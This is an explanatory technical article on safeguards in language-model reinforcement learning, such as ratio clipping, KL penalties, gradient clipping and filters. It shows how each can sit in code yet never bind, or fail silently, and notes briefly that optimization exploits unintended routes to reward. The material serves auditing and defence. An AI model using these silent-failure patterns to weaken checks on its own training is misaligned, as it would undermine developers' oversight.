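# Detecting training safeguards that are present in code but never bind

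## What it means for a training safeguard to bind

A training safeguard is any part of a machine-learning pipeline that limits how optimization can change a model or what data and information it can use. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large collections of text. Much of their later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. This process raises the score by any available means, including ones nobody intended, and a single oversized adjustment can ruin a model that took weeks to train. Engineers therefore add limits on how far one batch of data can move the model, penalties for drifting away from an earlier version,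 filters on the training text, and rules about what the scoring procedure receives.

Any of these can sit in the code, appear in the configuration file and log a number at every step without changing the finished model. The safeguard may still be working properly. A speed limiter set to 120 km/h has no effect on a van that never exceeds 90, but neither does one with a cut cable, so driving at 90 doesn't reveal whether the limiter works. Telling such cases apart in a training pipeline requires knowing where each safeguard sits in the training step, along with a few ideas from optimization theory, the branch of mathematics in which "binding" has an exact meaning.

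### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy samples completions token by token for a batch of prompts. A reward function scores each completion. It may be a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences, or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. The pipeline converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a completion did than expected, and the optimizer uses them to take one or more gradient steps. The cycle then repeats with new completions. Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs of thousands or even millions of such batches.

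Data filters run before the training step begins. They remove documents or prompts that should not reach the policy: duplicates, personal information, and questions that also appear in the tests developers will later use to judge the model. Other filters run between sampling and scoring and determine which text the reward function receives. A pipeline may remove the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so that the reward depends only on the answer and training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Lambert gives another example. Pipelines commonly cap completion length, and a reward model returns unpredictable scores for answers that the cap has cut off. The remedy is to score only completions that finish with the model's own end-of-sequence token and to penalize the rest.

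How the pipeline computes advantages depends on the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on which many early efforts to train chatbots built, uses an additional network to estimate what score to expect from each point in a completion, and measures the outcome against that estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO popular for reasoning tasks, does without the extra network. It samples a group of completions to the same prompt and computes

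Aᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four completions get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the update, regardless of any later safeguards.

### Safeguards on the update

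After the first gradient step on a batch the data are slightly stale, because an earlier version of the policy wrote them. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the importance ratio r = π(token) / πold(token), the current policy's probability of a sampled token divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. They then maximize, averaged over tokens,

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

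where A is the advantage, clip forces r into the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is a small number, often 0.2. This is ratio clipping. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises that probability until it reaches 0.12; beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the same thing happens below 0.08. A rewarded token whose probability other updates have pushed down to 0.07 keeps its full gradient, since that gradient leads back toward the interval.

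Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the resulting gradient for a single token as a product:

𝟏clip · A · r · ∇ log π(token)

The indicator 𝟏clip is 0 for a clipped token and 1 for every other token. Clipping affects the updates only through this indicator, so if it stays at 1 throughout a run, the updates are the same as without clipping. This happens when the pipeline makes exactly one update per batch, because r then stays at 1.

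PPO's clipping limits how much the objective can gain from a change in the probability ratio r, but it doesn't limit the ratio itself. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows this by rewriting the objective as min(r·A, A + ε|A|), where A is the advantage. For a fixed positive advantage, every ratio from 1 + ε upward gives the same objective value. According to Liu, ratios stay moderate in practice for other reasons: optimization starts from r = 1, one network produces all the ratios so that updates pull against each other, and advantages are noisy. Liu also proves that if an action's advantage is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the best ratio for that action considered alone lies inside the clipping interval, so clipping acts as a true limit. But when the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, the best ratio can fall outside the interval. PPO's predecessor,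 Trust Region Policy Optimization, set a hard bound on how far the new policy could diverge from the old one.

Clipping also measures drift only within a batch, because πold changes with every batch. A token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 ten times running, from 0.01 to about 0.06, without its ratio once leaving the interval. A KL penalty covers the longer distance. It compares the policy with a reference policy, typically a frozen copy from just before reinforcement learning began, and the pipeline maximizes

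reward − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π − log πref over text that the policy writes, and β sets the strength. PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward, token by token, before they compute advantages. GRPO in its standard form puts it into the loss as a separate term. Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common as developers moved to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that many such pipelines switch them off entirely. The code for the penalty may well remain, multiplied by zero.

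The last safeguard in the step acts on the gradient as a whole. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its length and c a threshold, gradient-norm clipping hands the optimizer

g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

With a clipping threshold of c = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and a gradient of length 0.3 passes unchanged. Neither changes direction. The effect on training depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a constant factor applied to every gradient cancels out almost completely. Zhang and colleagues also remark that Adam makes the size of updates largely insensitive to the scale of the gradients. Under Adam, gradient-norm clipping therefore matters mainly because it reduces the weight of an unusually large gradient relative to the gradients from neighbouring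 steps.

### Slack and the price of a limit

Optimization theory studies how to minimize f₀(x) subject to constraints f₁(x) ≤ 0, …, fₘ(x) ≤ 0. A constraint has slack if the solution is strictly within its limit. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, also called a shadow price. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* introduces this name with the example of a firm that makes several goods, where the multiplier on a scarce input is what a little more of that input would be worth to the firm. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel show in *Convex Optimization* that loosening limit i by a small amount u lowers the minimum of f₀ by about λᵢ·u, provided that this minimum varies smoothly with the limit.

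A constraint's slack and its multiplier obey a rule called complementary slackness: at the solution, λᵢ·fᵢ(x) = 0 for every constraint. For most convex problems (roughly, problems with a single valley), the best lower bound built from the objective plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers equals the true optimum. This forces the products λᵢ·fᵢ(x) to sum to zero. Since λᵢ is never negative and fᵢ(x) is never positive, no product can be above zero, so each must be zero. No constraint can therefore have both slack and a positive multiplier, though both can be zero. In a lecture, Boyd describes the lists of slacks and multipliers as having complementary patterns of zeros.

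If we maximize −(x − 3)², which peaks at x = 3, under one limit at a time, x ≤ 2 binds but x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 3 do not. In each case, the multiplier equals the function's slope at the solution, −2(x − 3). Under x ≤ 5, the solution is x = 3, two units below the limit. The multiplier is zero, and removing the limit changes nothing. Under x ≤ 3, the solution is exactly at the limit, but the slope there is zero, so the multiplier is still zero and removing the limit still changes nothing. Under x ≤ 2, the solution moves to x = 2, where the slope and the multiplier are both 2. Loosening this limit to 2.1 raises the maximum from −1 to −0.81, a gain of 0.19, which is close to the estimate of 0.2 from multiplying the multiplier by the 0.1 change in the limit.

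When all three limits apply together, x ≤ 2 still binds, but x ≤ 3 now has one unit of slack where before it had none. Whether a limit binds depends on what else is in force, and the same is true in training code. Lambert prints a code fragment that corrects for small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. The fragment clamps the logarithm of a probability ratio to the range from −10 to 10, exponentiates it, and caps the resulting weight at 2. The clamp alone would allow weights up to about 22,000, so the cap always sets the upper limit, and one could delete the upper half of the clamp without changing any weight. Without the cap, the clamp would be the only upper bound.

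The theory applies only partly to neural-network training, which is not convex. In a convex problem, a zero multiplier guarantees that loosening the constraint by any amount would not improve the solution. Wächter's slides on nonlinear optimization show a nonconvex problem with two local minima, where the same constraint is active at one and inactive at the other, where it "might as well not be there". Similarly, a safeguard may keep a run out of a bad region during the first hundred steps and have slack for the rest of training. Someone who inspected only the last steps would call it superfluous, although it determined where the run ended up.

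### Why a penalty has no threshold

A KL penalty fits this scheme only in part, because it lowers the objective as divergence grows but sets no limit on divergence. Suppose we replace the constraint x ≤ 2 in the example with a penalty of βx. The maximum of −(x − 3)² − βx is at x = 3 − β/2. With β = 2, the value of the multiplier, the solution is x = 2, the same as under the constraint. With β = 0.001, it is x = 2.9995. Any β above zero moves the solution, if only slightly, so a penalty can be weak or strong but never slack.

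The limit and the fixed penalty give different results when the incentive to exceed the limit grows. If the top of the hill moves from 3 to 30, the limit x ≤ 2 still holds, and its multiplier rises from 2 to 56. The penalty of 2 per unit, which gave the same answer as the limit before, now lets x rise to 29. This can happen in reinforcement learning, since a policy may find larger rewards late in a run while β stays where the developers set it.

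Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using one update per batch and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The reward still crashed to zero around step 900. They tried only that coefficient in this set-up, but a strong enough penalty did prevent collapse with a related objective that also lacked clipping.

### Active, binding, slack and inoperative

Textbooks call a constraint active whenever the solution sits exactly at the limit. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* uses this definition, which would count x ≤ 3 in the example as active even though that limit does nothing. Training pipelines need a stricter definition. A safeguard is **active** at a given step if it changes the update, the data or the reward at that step. It is **binding** if removing or loosening it would change the result of training.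 It is **slack** if nothing has reached its limit but it would act if something did. It is **inoperative** if it cannot act in the given configuration, even when the thing it guards against happens.

A safeguard can be active at a single step, but whether it binds depends on the whole run. A safeguard that binds must have been active at some point, but an active safeguard doesn't necessarily bind. For example, clipping may remove the gradient from a few tokens per batch without changing the finished model in any way that matters. A safeguard can also trigger without being active, because the trigger may not change the update. Zhang and colleagues propose a safeguard that discards completions to which the policy already assigns very high probability. On Countdown it blocked 24.7% of training tokens, but 48.9% of those had an advantage of zero and would have contributed no gradient anyway,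 so the safeguard changed the update for only about an eighth of all tokens.

| Safeguard | Slack (for a penalty: weak) | Inoperative |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Ratios move but stay inside the interval | Ratios cannot leave 1 |
| KL penalty | β is small, or the policy has hardly moved | β is zero |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Gradient lengths stay below c | The code rescales the gradient after the optimizer has used it |
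| Data filter | No document matches the filter | The pipeline trains on the unfiltered copy |
| Rule on the reward's input | No completion contains the excluded text | The rule searches for a marker that this model never writes |

Slack and inoperative safeguards can leave the same log, but only the inoperative one is a fault. A typical gradient-norm clipping routine measures the length of the gradient, rescales the gradient if the length exceeds c, and returns the measured length for the log. If a programmer calls the routine after the optimizer step, the rescaling affects nothing, but the logged lengths still look plausible. As long as these lengths stay below c, a correctly placed call would not have changed the gradient either, and the two runs produce identical numbers. The runs differ only after a gradient longer than c arrives, which is when the safeguard is needed. The rule about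 unfinished answers can also fail without the log showing it. A count of zero truncated completions may mean that every answer ended in time, or that the code compares the last token with the wrong end marker and counts cut-off answers as finished.

Five kinds of evidence help tell the cases apart. A derivation from the equations and the configuration can prove that a safeguard cannot act, or that its expected effect is zero. Logged statistics count how often it acted, if the counter measures what its name suggests. An ablation compares the results of training with and without the safeguard. An injected violation is a deliberately created case that a working safeguard must catch. Incident reports describe cases in which developers discovered, sometimes long afterwards, that a safeguard had been doing nothing.

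## When the mathematics shows that clipping cannot act

A few lines of calculus and two or three numbers from the configuration file are enough to determine whether ratio clipping can act. This derivation needs no training run, so it takes fewer resources than the other four kinds of evidence. In one common configuration, it shows that ratio clipping cannot act. The effect of gradient-norm clipping is harder to derive because it depends on the optimizer and on how much the gradients vary.

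### The gradient of the clipped objective

Zhang and colleagues derive the gradient of the clipped objective, min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), separately for positive and negative values of the advantage A.

If A is positive, the minimum picks the smaller of r and 1 + ε. The objective is r·A up to r = 1 + ε and stays constant beyond that point. If A is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order, so the minimum picks the larger of r and 1 − ε. The objective is then r·A from r = 1 − ε upward and constant below. A constant has no gradient. The gradient is therefore either A·∇r or zero, and the clip indicator records which:

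𝟏clip = 1 if (A > 0 and r ≤ 1 + ε) or (A < 0 and r ≥ 1 − ε), and 0 otherwise

That leaves ∇r. The old probability πold is a stored number that does not depend on the current weights, so ∇r = ∇π/πold. Multiplying and dividing by π turns this into r·∇ log π. Statisticians call ∇ log π the score. It is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the token's log-probability fastest. The result is the product quoted earlier, in which the clipping width ε appears only inside the indicator:

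∇L = 𝟏clip · A · r · ∇ log π(token)

### One update per batch

When the pipeline computes its first gradient on a fresh batch, the current policy is still the one that generated the batch, so π = πold and r = 1 for every token. Since 1 lies inside the clipping interval for any positive ε, the indicator is 1 for every token and the gradient reduces to the plain policy gradient, A·∇ log π. A fully on-policy pipeline then discards the batch, so it never computes a gradient at any other ratio. Two runs that are identical except that one uses ε = 0.001 and the other ε = 0.5 therefore produce the same model.

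The gradient can still be nonzero when the ratio is always 1. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, writes the ratio for this case as the current probability divided by a frozen copy of itself. Only the numerator depends on the weights, so the ratio's gradient equals the gradient of the log-probability.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) to allow several passes over the same data. They note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at r = 1. Later pipelines kept the clipped objective but dropped the repeated passes. Hugging Face states that with one update per generation, the default in TRL, the clipped objective simplifies to the unclipped one. Setting a clipping width therefore has no effect if the other defaults are unchanged.

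One such update can move a policy well outside the clipping interval. Suppose the policy has two actions and a single weight z, and picks the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 both actions have probability 0.5. The policy samples the first action, the advantage is 1 and the learning rate is 10. The score is 1 − p = 0.5, so the update adds 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 to z. The first action's probability rises to 0.993, which makes the ratio of new to old probability 1.99, above the clipping limit of 1.2. But the pipeline computed the ratio before the update, when it was 1, so the logged clip fraction is 0. The next batch comes from the new policy, which is now πold, so the ratio starts again from 1.

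The KL divergence between the old and new policies in this example is about 1.8. Schulman and colleagues show a first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot with a divergence of about 0.02. The learning rate of 10 in this example is deliberately unrealistic; Zhang and colleagues trained with 0.000001. At realistic rates, the policy drifts over hundreds of small steps, each starting at a ratio of 1. In Zhang and colleagues' fully on-policy runs, training eventually collapsed.

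### What moves the ratio away from 1

When the probability ratio r moves away from 1, the usual cause is more than one update per batch. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, the pipeline collected answers to 128 prompts at a time. It made two updates per batch with minibatches of 64 prompts but only one with minibatches of 128, so clipping could act only with the smaller minibatches. Even with two updates, the first happens at r = 1, so clipping can act on at most half of all updates. The second minibatch also holds different answers from the first, so its ratios move only as much as training on the first minibatch changes the probabilities of the answers in the second.

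Robotics pipelines reuse their data far more than language-model pipelines do. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) trained simulated robots with ten passes over each batch of 2,048 samples, in minibatches of 64. This makes 320 updates per batch, and ratios can differ from 1 in all but the first. Results about clipping from that setting may not apply to a language-model pipeline that makes one, two or four updates per batch.

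Configuration files rarely state the number of updates directly, but in TRL it follows from two comparisons. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio for a whole answer. It warns that GSPO has an effect only if the number of steps per generation exceeds the number of gradient-accumulation steps, or if the pipeline goes over each batch more than once. Otherwise GSPO is "effectively equivalent to no modification". The recommended configuration splits each batch into four minibatches and uses a very narrow clipping interval, with ε = 0.0003 on the lower side and 0.0004 on the upper. Someone who copied the two ε values but not the split would have a safeguard that looks extremely strict but has no effect.

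The library verl also has separate settings for the two batch sizes. Its performance tuning guide notes that a larger training batch means fewer rounds of sampling but more off-policy drift. An auditor has to check what each number counts. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report a training batch size of 128, a rollout batch size of 128, eight answers per prompt and one pass over the data. This means one update per batch if both sizes count prompts, but eight if the training batch counts answers and the rollout batch counts prompts. They observed clipping in about 1% of ratios, which suggests there were eight updates.

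Stale samples can also make the ratios differ from 1 at the first update. In an asynchronous pipeline, some machines keep generating text while others update the weights, so a batch may come from a policy several versions old. The ratios reflect this only if πold is the probability under the version that generated the text. If the pipeline recomputes πold with the current weights just before training, the ratios start at 1 and clipping no longer responds to the staleness.

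A third cause is numerical differences between the program that generates text and the program that trains on it. Hugging Face traces these differences to precision and hardware optimization, and explains that they make nominally on-policy training off-policy. If the pipeline takes πold from the generating program, these differences alone can trigger clipping. Even a single program may not give the same numbers twice. In August 2025, verl's maintainers merged a fix by the contributor sahilpatelsp, who reported that two forward passes over the same batch gave different log-probabilities. The fix detects on-policy training and sets the old log-probabilities equal to the new ones, so the ratio in the code is exactly 1, as in the formula.

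### Large ratios that clipping lets through

Once ratios move, clipping applies to only half of the ways they can leave the interval. The table uses ε = 0.2, and its fourth column gives 𝟏clip·A·r, the factor that multiplies the score.

| Ratio | Advantage | Objective | Factor on the score | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 1.2 | 0 | None: clipped |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 | Pushes its probability down, toward the interval |
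| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pushes its probability up, toward the interval |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | None: clipped |

The two unclipped rows are deliberate. Schulman and colleagues explain that the objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the simpler rule of clipping the ratio on both sides regardless of the advantage. A token that other updates had pushed out of the interval in the wrong direction then had no gradient to bring it back, and performance was extremely poor.

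In the row with a ratio of 3 and a negative advantage, the gradient pushes in the right direction, but its size grows with the ratio and has no upper limit. If updates on other text have made a token 50 times more likely and its own answer scored badly, that token enters the gradient with 50 times its normal weight. Liu and colleagues argue that a few such tokens can dominate the gradient and ruin a run. A common remedy, dual clipping, also removes the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio exceeds a second limit. verl's documentation gives 3.0 as the default for this limit. Liu and colleagues found that dual clipping stabilized their runs, but they point out that it removes the gradient from the tokens whose probability has risen most, which training should push down.

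The upper limit also never binds for tokens that already had a high enough probability. No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio can be at most 1/πold. With ε = 0.2, the ratio cannot pass 1.2 for any token whose old probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, however many updates the pipeline makes. Language models assign such high probabilities to many of the tokens they write, since much of a sentence is predictable from what came before.

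A small change in the probability of these tokens can also matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues prove that changing a token's probability p by a small δ changes the policy by a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), which grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose one token goes from 0.10 to 0.12 and another from 0.9 to 0.999. The first token's ratio of 1.2 reaches the clipping limit, although the KL divergence is only about 0.002. The second token's ratio is only 1.11, so clipping does not affect it, but the divergence is about 0.37, more than 180 times as large.

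### A clipped token can keep moving

The objective is flat for a clipped token, so the token's own gradient stops pushing its ratio further out but does not pull it back. A token just inside the clipping boundary still has its full gradient, and a single step can carry its ratio well past the boundary. Once outside, the ratio can keep changing because the token shares its weights with every other token in the batch. Wang and colleagues derive when this moves the ratio further out. Let g be the gradient of the objective over the whole batch. A small step of size s along g changes a token's ratio r by about s·⟨g, ∇r⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. A clipped token contributes nothing to g, but if ⟨g, ∇r⟩ has the same sign as the token's advantage, the other samples push its ratio further out. In data from a million samples on simulated control tasks, this condition held in 25%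 to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Ratios rose above 4 on almost every task, although the clipping interval ended at 1.2.

Momentum has the same effect, because an optimizer with momentum adds part of its previous step to the next one. Suppose the pipeline in the two-action example makes a second update on the same sample. The ratio is 1.99 and the advantage is positive, so the gradient is zero. Plain gradient ascent would leave z at 5. With a momentum of 0.9, the optimizer repeats nine tenths of the previous step and moves z to 9.5. The probability of the other action, already down to 0.0067, falls by another factor of about 90. The logged clip fraction for this update would be 100%.

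Even if every sampled token's ratio stayed inside the clipping interval, the new policy could still be far from the old one. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the limits. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the policy samples the first. If the new policy assigns them 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8, and it grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and the ratio measures the change in probability of only one of them.

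Both groups propose adding a gradient that pushes the policy back. Wang and colleagues replace the flat part of the objective with one that slopes the other way, so that a token outside the interval has a gradient toward it. They call this rollback, and they also trigger it by KL divergence instead of the ratio. Liu and colleagues keep the flat part and add a small penalty on the divergence between the old policy and the current one. Inside the interval, the reward dominates a token's gradient. Outside it, only the penalty remains, and it counteracts further drift, including drift from momentum.

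### Clipping as a KL term for each sample

Papers on PPO usually present clipping and KL penalties as alternatives. Colletti and Holzinger show that the gradient of the clipped objective is identical to that of an objective with a KL term, provided that each sample has its own coefficient. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, estimated on samples from the old one, depends on the weights only through −log π. Subtracting β times that divergence therefore adds β·log π to the objective, and the gradient for one token becomes

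(r·A + β) · ∇ log π(token)

If β is 0 for every unclipped token and −r·A for every clipped one, the gradient equals that of the clipped objective for all weights except those that put some ratio exactly on the boundary, where the clipped objective has a kink. For example, a clipped token with r = 1.5 and A = 2 would normally have a factor of 3 on its score. Its β is −3, so the sum is zero, just as with clipping.

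As a check, Colletti and Holzinger trained policies with both versions on seven control tasks, with five random seeds each. Both versions had the same average final return on every task, for example 2,193 on a simulated four-legged robot. A conventional penalty with one coefficient for all samples reached only 16 on that task. They attribute the gap to the shared coefficient, because one large enough to restrain the few samples that have moved too far also holds back all the others.

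The agreement between the two versions confirms that their code matches the algebra, but it is not new evidence about how well clipping works. The identity is true partly by definition, because the coefficient is defined as whatever cancels the token's gradient, and the code treats it as a constant when differentiating. Any rule that deletes gradients could be described in the same way. The term also differs in sign from a normal penalty, which has a positive β and so always raises the probability of tokens that the old policy sampled. Here the coefficient is negative for clipped tokens with a positive advantage.

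The reformulation is still useful because it expresses the limits of clipping as a single coefficient. When clipping acts, the coefficient exactly cancels the push on a token, so it does not pull the token back. A coefficient larger than r·|A| in size would. With one update per batch, no token is ever outside the interval, so every coefficient is zero and ratio clipping is equivalent to a KL penalty with a coefficient of zero.

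### Gradient-norm clipping under Adam

Under plain gradient descent, gradient-norm clipping at a threshold c directly caps the size of the step. Under Adam the effect is less direct, because the step depends on two running averages for each weight. Leaving out corrections for the first steps, these are

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

where g is the gradient for that weight (β₁ and β₂ have nothing to do with the KL coefficient). Adam then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Multiply every gradient by 0.1, and both m and √v shrink to a tenth, so the step stays the same.

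The clipping threshold c can cancel out of Adam's update. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) derives this for a form of private training that clips each example's gradient separately, and the algebra also holds for the gradient of a whole batch. If c is smaller than every gradient norm in the run, clipping turns each gradient g into c·g/‖g‖. Every gradient then contains the same factor c, which cancels in m/√v. Any threshold below the smallest norm therefore gives the same run, except for the effect of a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to √v to avoid dividing by zero. This constant starts to matter when a model with a billion weights has a gradient of length 0.001, because a typical entry is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

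Clipping every step still differs from not clipping. *AutoClip* (2020) points out that under Adam it amounts to training with normalized gradients, so every batch counts equally, whereas without clipping a batch with a longer gradient counts for more. The size of this effect depends on how much the gradient lengths vary. If they all lie between 3.9 and 4.1, clipping changes almost nothing.

*Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD* (2022) compares training a 16-layer GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia text using Adam with a clipping threshold of 0.25 and without clipping. Clipping occurred on every batch. The final training loss was 2.79 with clipping and 2.76 without, and the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 27.92 with clipping and 27.97 without. In the terms used here, the safeguard was active at every step but did not noticeably bind. The comparison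 covers one small model and one threshold, on a run that was stable without clipping.

Rare spikes are a different matter. Take a single weight with a steady gradient of 1, so that m = v = 1 and the step is one unit. Then a gradient of 100 arrives, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999:

m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9
v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11.0
m/√v ≈ 3.3

The step is about 3.3 times the normal size. With clipping at 1, the gradient of 100 becomes 1 and the step stays normal.

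With these settings and a steady gradient beforehand, a gradient 100 times too large produces a step about 3.3 times normal, and no single spike of any size can produce a much larger one. Adam thus provides some of the protection that people expect from clipping. The longer-lasting damage is in v. If the gradient returns to 1 after the spike, m recovers within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. In the example, the steps remain too large for 13 more updates, then shrink to less than a third of normal by about the fiftieth, and are still below half after a thousand. After a spike of 1,000, the weight would be moving at about 5% of its normal speed a thousand updates later. Clipping the spike prevents both the oversized steps and the slowdown that follows. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (2024) makes a theoretical case for clipping when very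 large gradients are rare but not negligible. Its results concern relatives of Adam that use one scaling factor for all weights.

The threshold must also match the scale of the gradients, because gradient-norm clipping under Adam does not limit the step itself. If a weight's gradient has long been 0.001 and jumps to 1, a threshold of 1 does nothing, and the step is again about 3.2 times normal. *Adafactor* (2018) identifies the same lag in v as a cause of oversized steps and proposes update clipping, which measures and caps the step itself, after the division by √v.

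In a large network, the clip can also affect weights that had no spike, because all the weights share one norm. If one tensor (a block of weights) spikes and the clip scales the full gradient to a hundredth, every other tensor loses 99% of its gradient for that step. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *AGGC*, call this a spill-over effect and propose separate thresholds for groups of weights. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), where AI agents adjusted the optimizer during training, one agent traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes it had logged to a single component of an image-generation model. The agent gave each tensor its own threshold and kept the global one only as a backstop. Under Adam, a single spill-over shortens the next step by only about 10% for a tensor with steady gradients, because m falls from 1 to about 0.9 and v barely changes, though the effect of frequent spikes would add up.

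Some runs clip every step, while others have a threshold that gradients rarely reach. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a language-model training run of about 81,000 steps with a threshold of 1. After the initial warm-up, clipping acted on only 0.16% of steps, and never on two in a row. A second rule skipped five optimizer steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, and only two batches triggered it, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88. A clipping threshold of 10 would therefore never have acted, and removing it would have changed nothing. The threshold of 1 acted on isolated outliers, where clipping does change Adam's steps, so clipping may have affected this run more than it affects a run in which every step is clipped.

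### From the formula to the running code

Derivation is most conclusive when it shows that clipping cannot act. If a pipeline makes one update per batch and computes πold from the same weights and in the same way as π, ratio clipping has no effect for any model, dataset or value of ε. No experiment could establish this as generally. Making four updates per batch allows the ratios to move but doesn't guarantee that clipping acts, because whether any ratio reaches 1.2 depends on the learning rate and the data. For gradient-norm clipping, the algebra gives only conditional results. For example, the threshold cancels if it is below every norm, and checking that condition requires measuring the norms.

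The program may not compute the formula that the algebra describes. For on-policy training, the formula gives a ratio of exactly 1, but verl's code produced slightly different values before the log-probability fix. An automated review found the fix's logic sound but reported that its first version used a variable before defining it, which would have crashed the program.

The same few lines could also fail silently, which is harder to notice than a crash. They overwrite the old log-probabilities with the new ones if a condition identifies the run as on-policy. If that condition were true by mistake in a run with four updates per batch, every ratio would be 1 at every update. The configuration would still list a clipping width, and anyone reasoning from it would wrongly conclude that clipping can act. Similarly, a derivation that assumes gradient-norm clipping happens before the optimizer step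 would not show that the code calls it afterwards, or that a library applies it to the wrong gradients.

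## When a KL penalty has no expected effect on the gradient

A training program can compute the KL divergence correctly and still do nothing to reduce it. A KL penalty restrains the policy only through its gradient, which programmers usually get by writing a formula for the loss and having software differentiate it automatically. For the simplest KL formula, this derivative averages to zero. The logged divergence is then accurate and the configured coefficient β is above zero, but on average the penalty does not push the policy back toward the reference policy.

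### Two effects of a change in the weights

A change in the weights affects the KL divergence in two ways. It alters the log-ratio, log π − log πref, of each text, and it also alters how often the policy writes that text. Let k be any quantity whose average over the policy's own samples equals the KL divergence. The product rule then gives

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ log π]

where E is the average over those samples. Automatic differentiation of k produces only E[∇k], because the samples are already fixed text when the software differentiates the loss. A pipeline that subtracts k from the reward as a plain number gets only E[k · ∇ log π], since the policy gradient multiplies the reward by the score. In general, neither part alone is the gradient of the KL divergence.

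Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive E[∇k] for three common estimators. To illustrate the derivation, suppose the two-action policy from the previous section now picks the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193. The policy's single weight z is its logit, the logarithm of the odds of the first action. The score is 0.2 when the policy samples the first action and −0.8 when it samples the second. Differentiating the exact divergence with respect to z gives 0.8 × 0.2 × log 4 = 0.222. Because this gradient is positive, gradient descent on the penalty lowers z and moves the policy toward the reference.

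### Three estimators, three gradients

The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is the log-ratio, log π − log πref, for the sampled action. The reference policy doesn't depend on the weights, so the derivative of the estimator is the score, the gradient of log π. For a softmax policy that picks between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the average score with respect to the first action's logit is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average is zero for every policy because the probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero.

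Many libraries use a variance-reduced estimator, log(π/πref) + πref/π − 1. The added term, πref/π − 1, averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the estimator still averages to KL(π ‖ πref), and every sample's estimate is non-negative. The estimator's derivative is the score times (1 − πref/π), which averages to 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.30. This is the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(πref ‖ π), which averages over text from the reference policy.

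The third estimator is half the square of the log-ratio. Its average here is 0.172, which differs from the true divergence. But its derivative, the log-ratio times the score, averages 0.222, which is the true gradient.

| Estimator | Average value | Expected gradient in the loss | Expected gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Variance-reduced | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
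| Squared | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |

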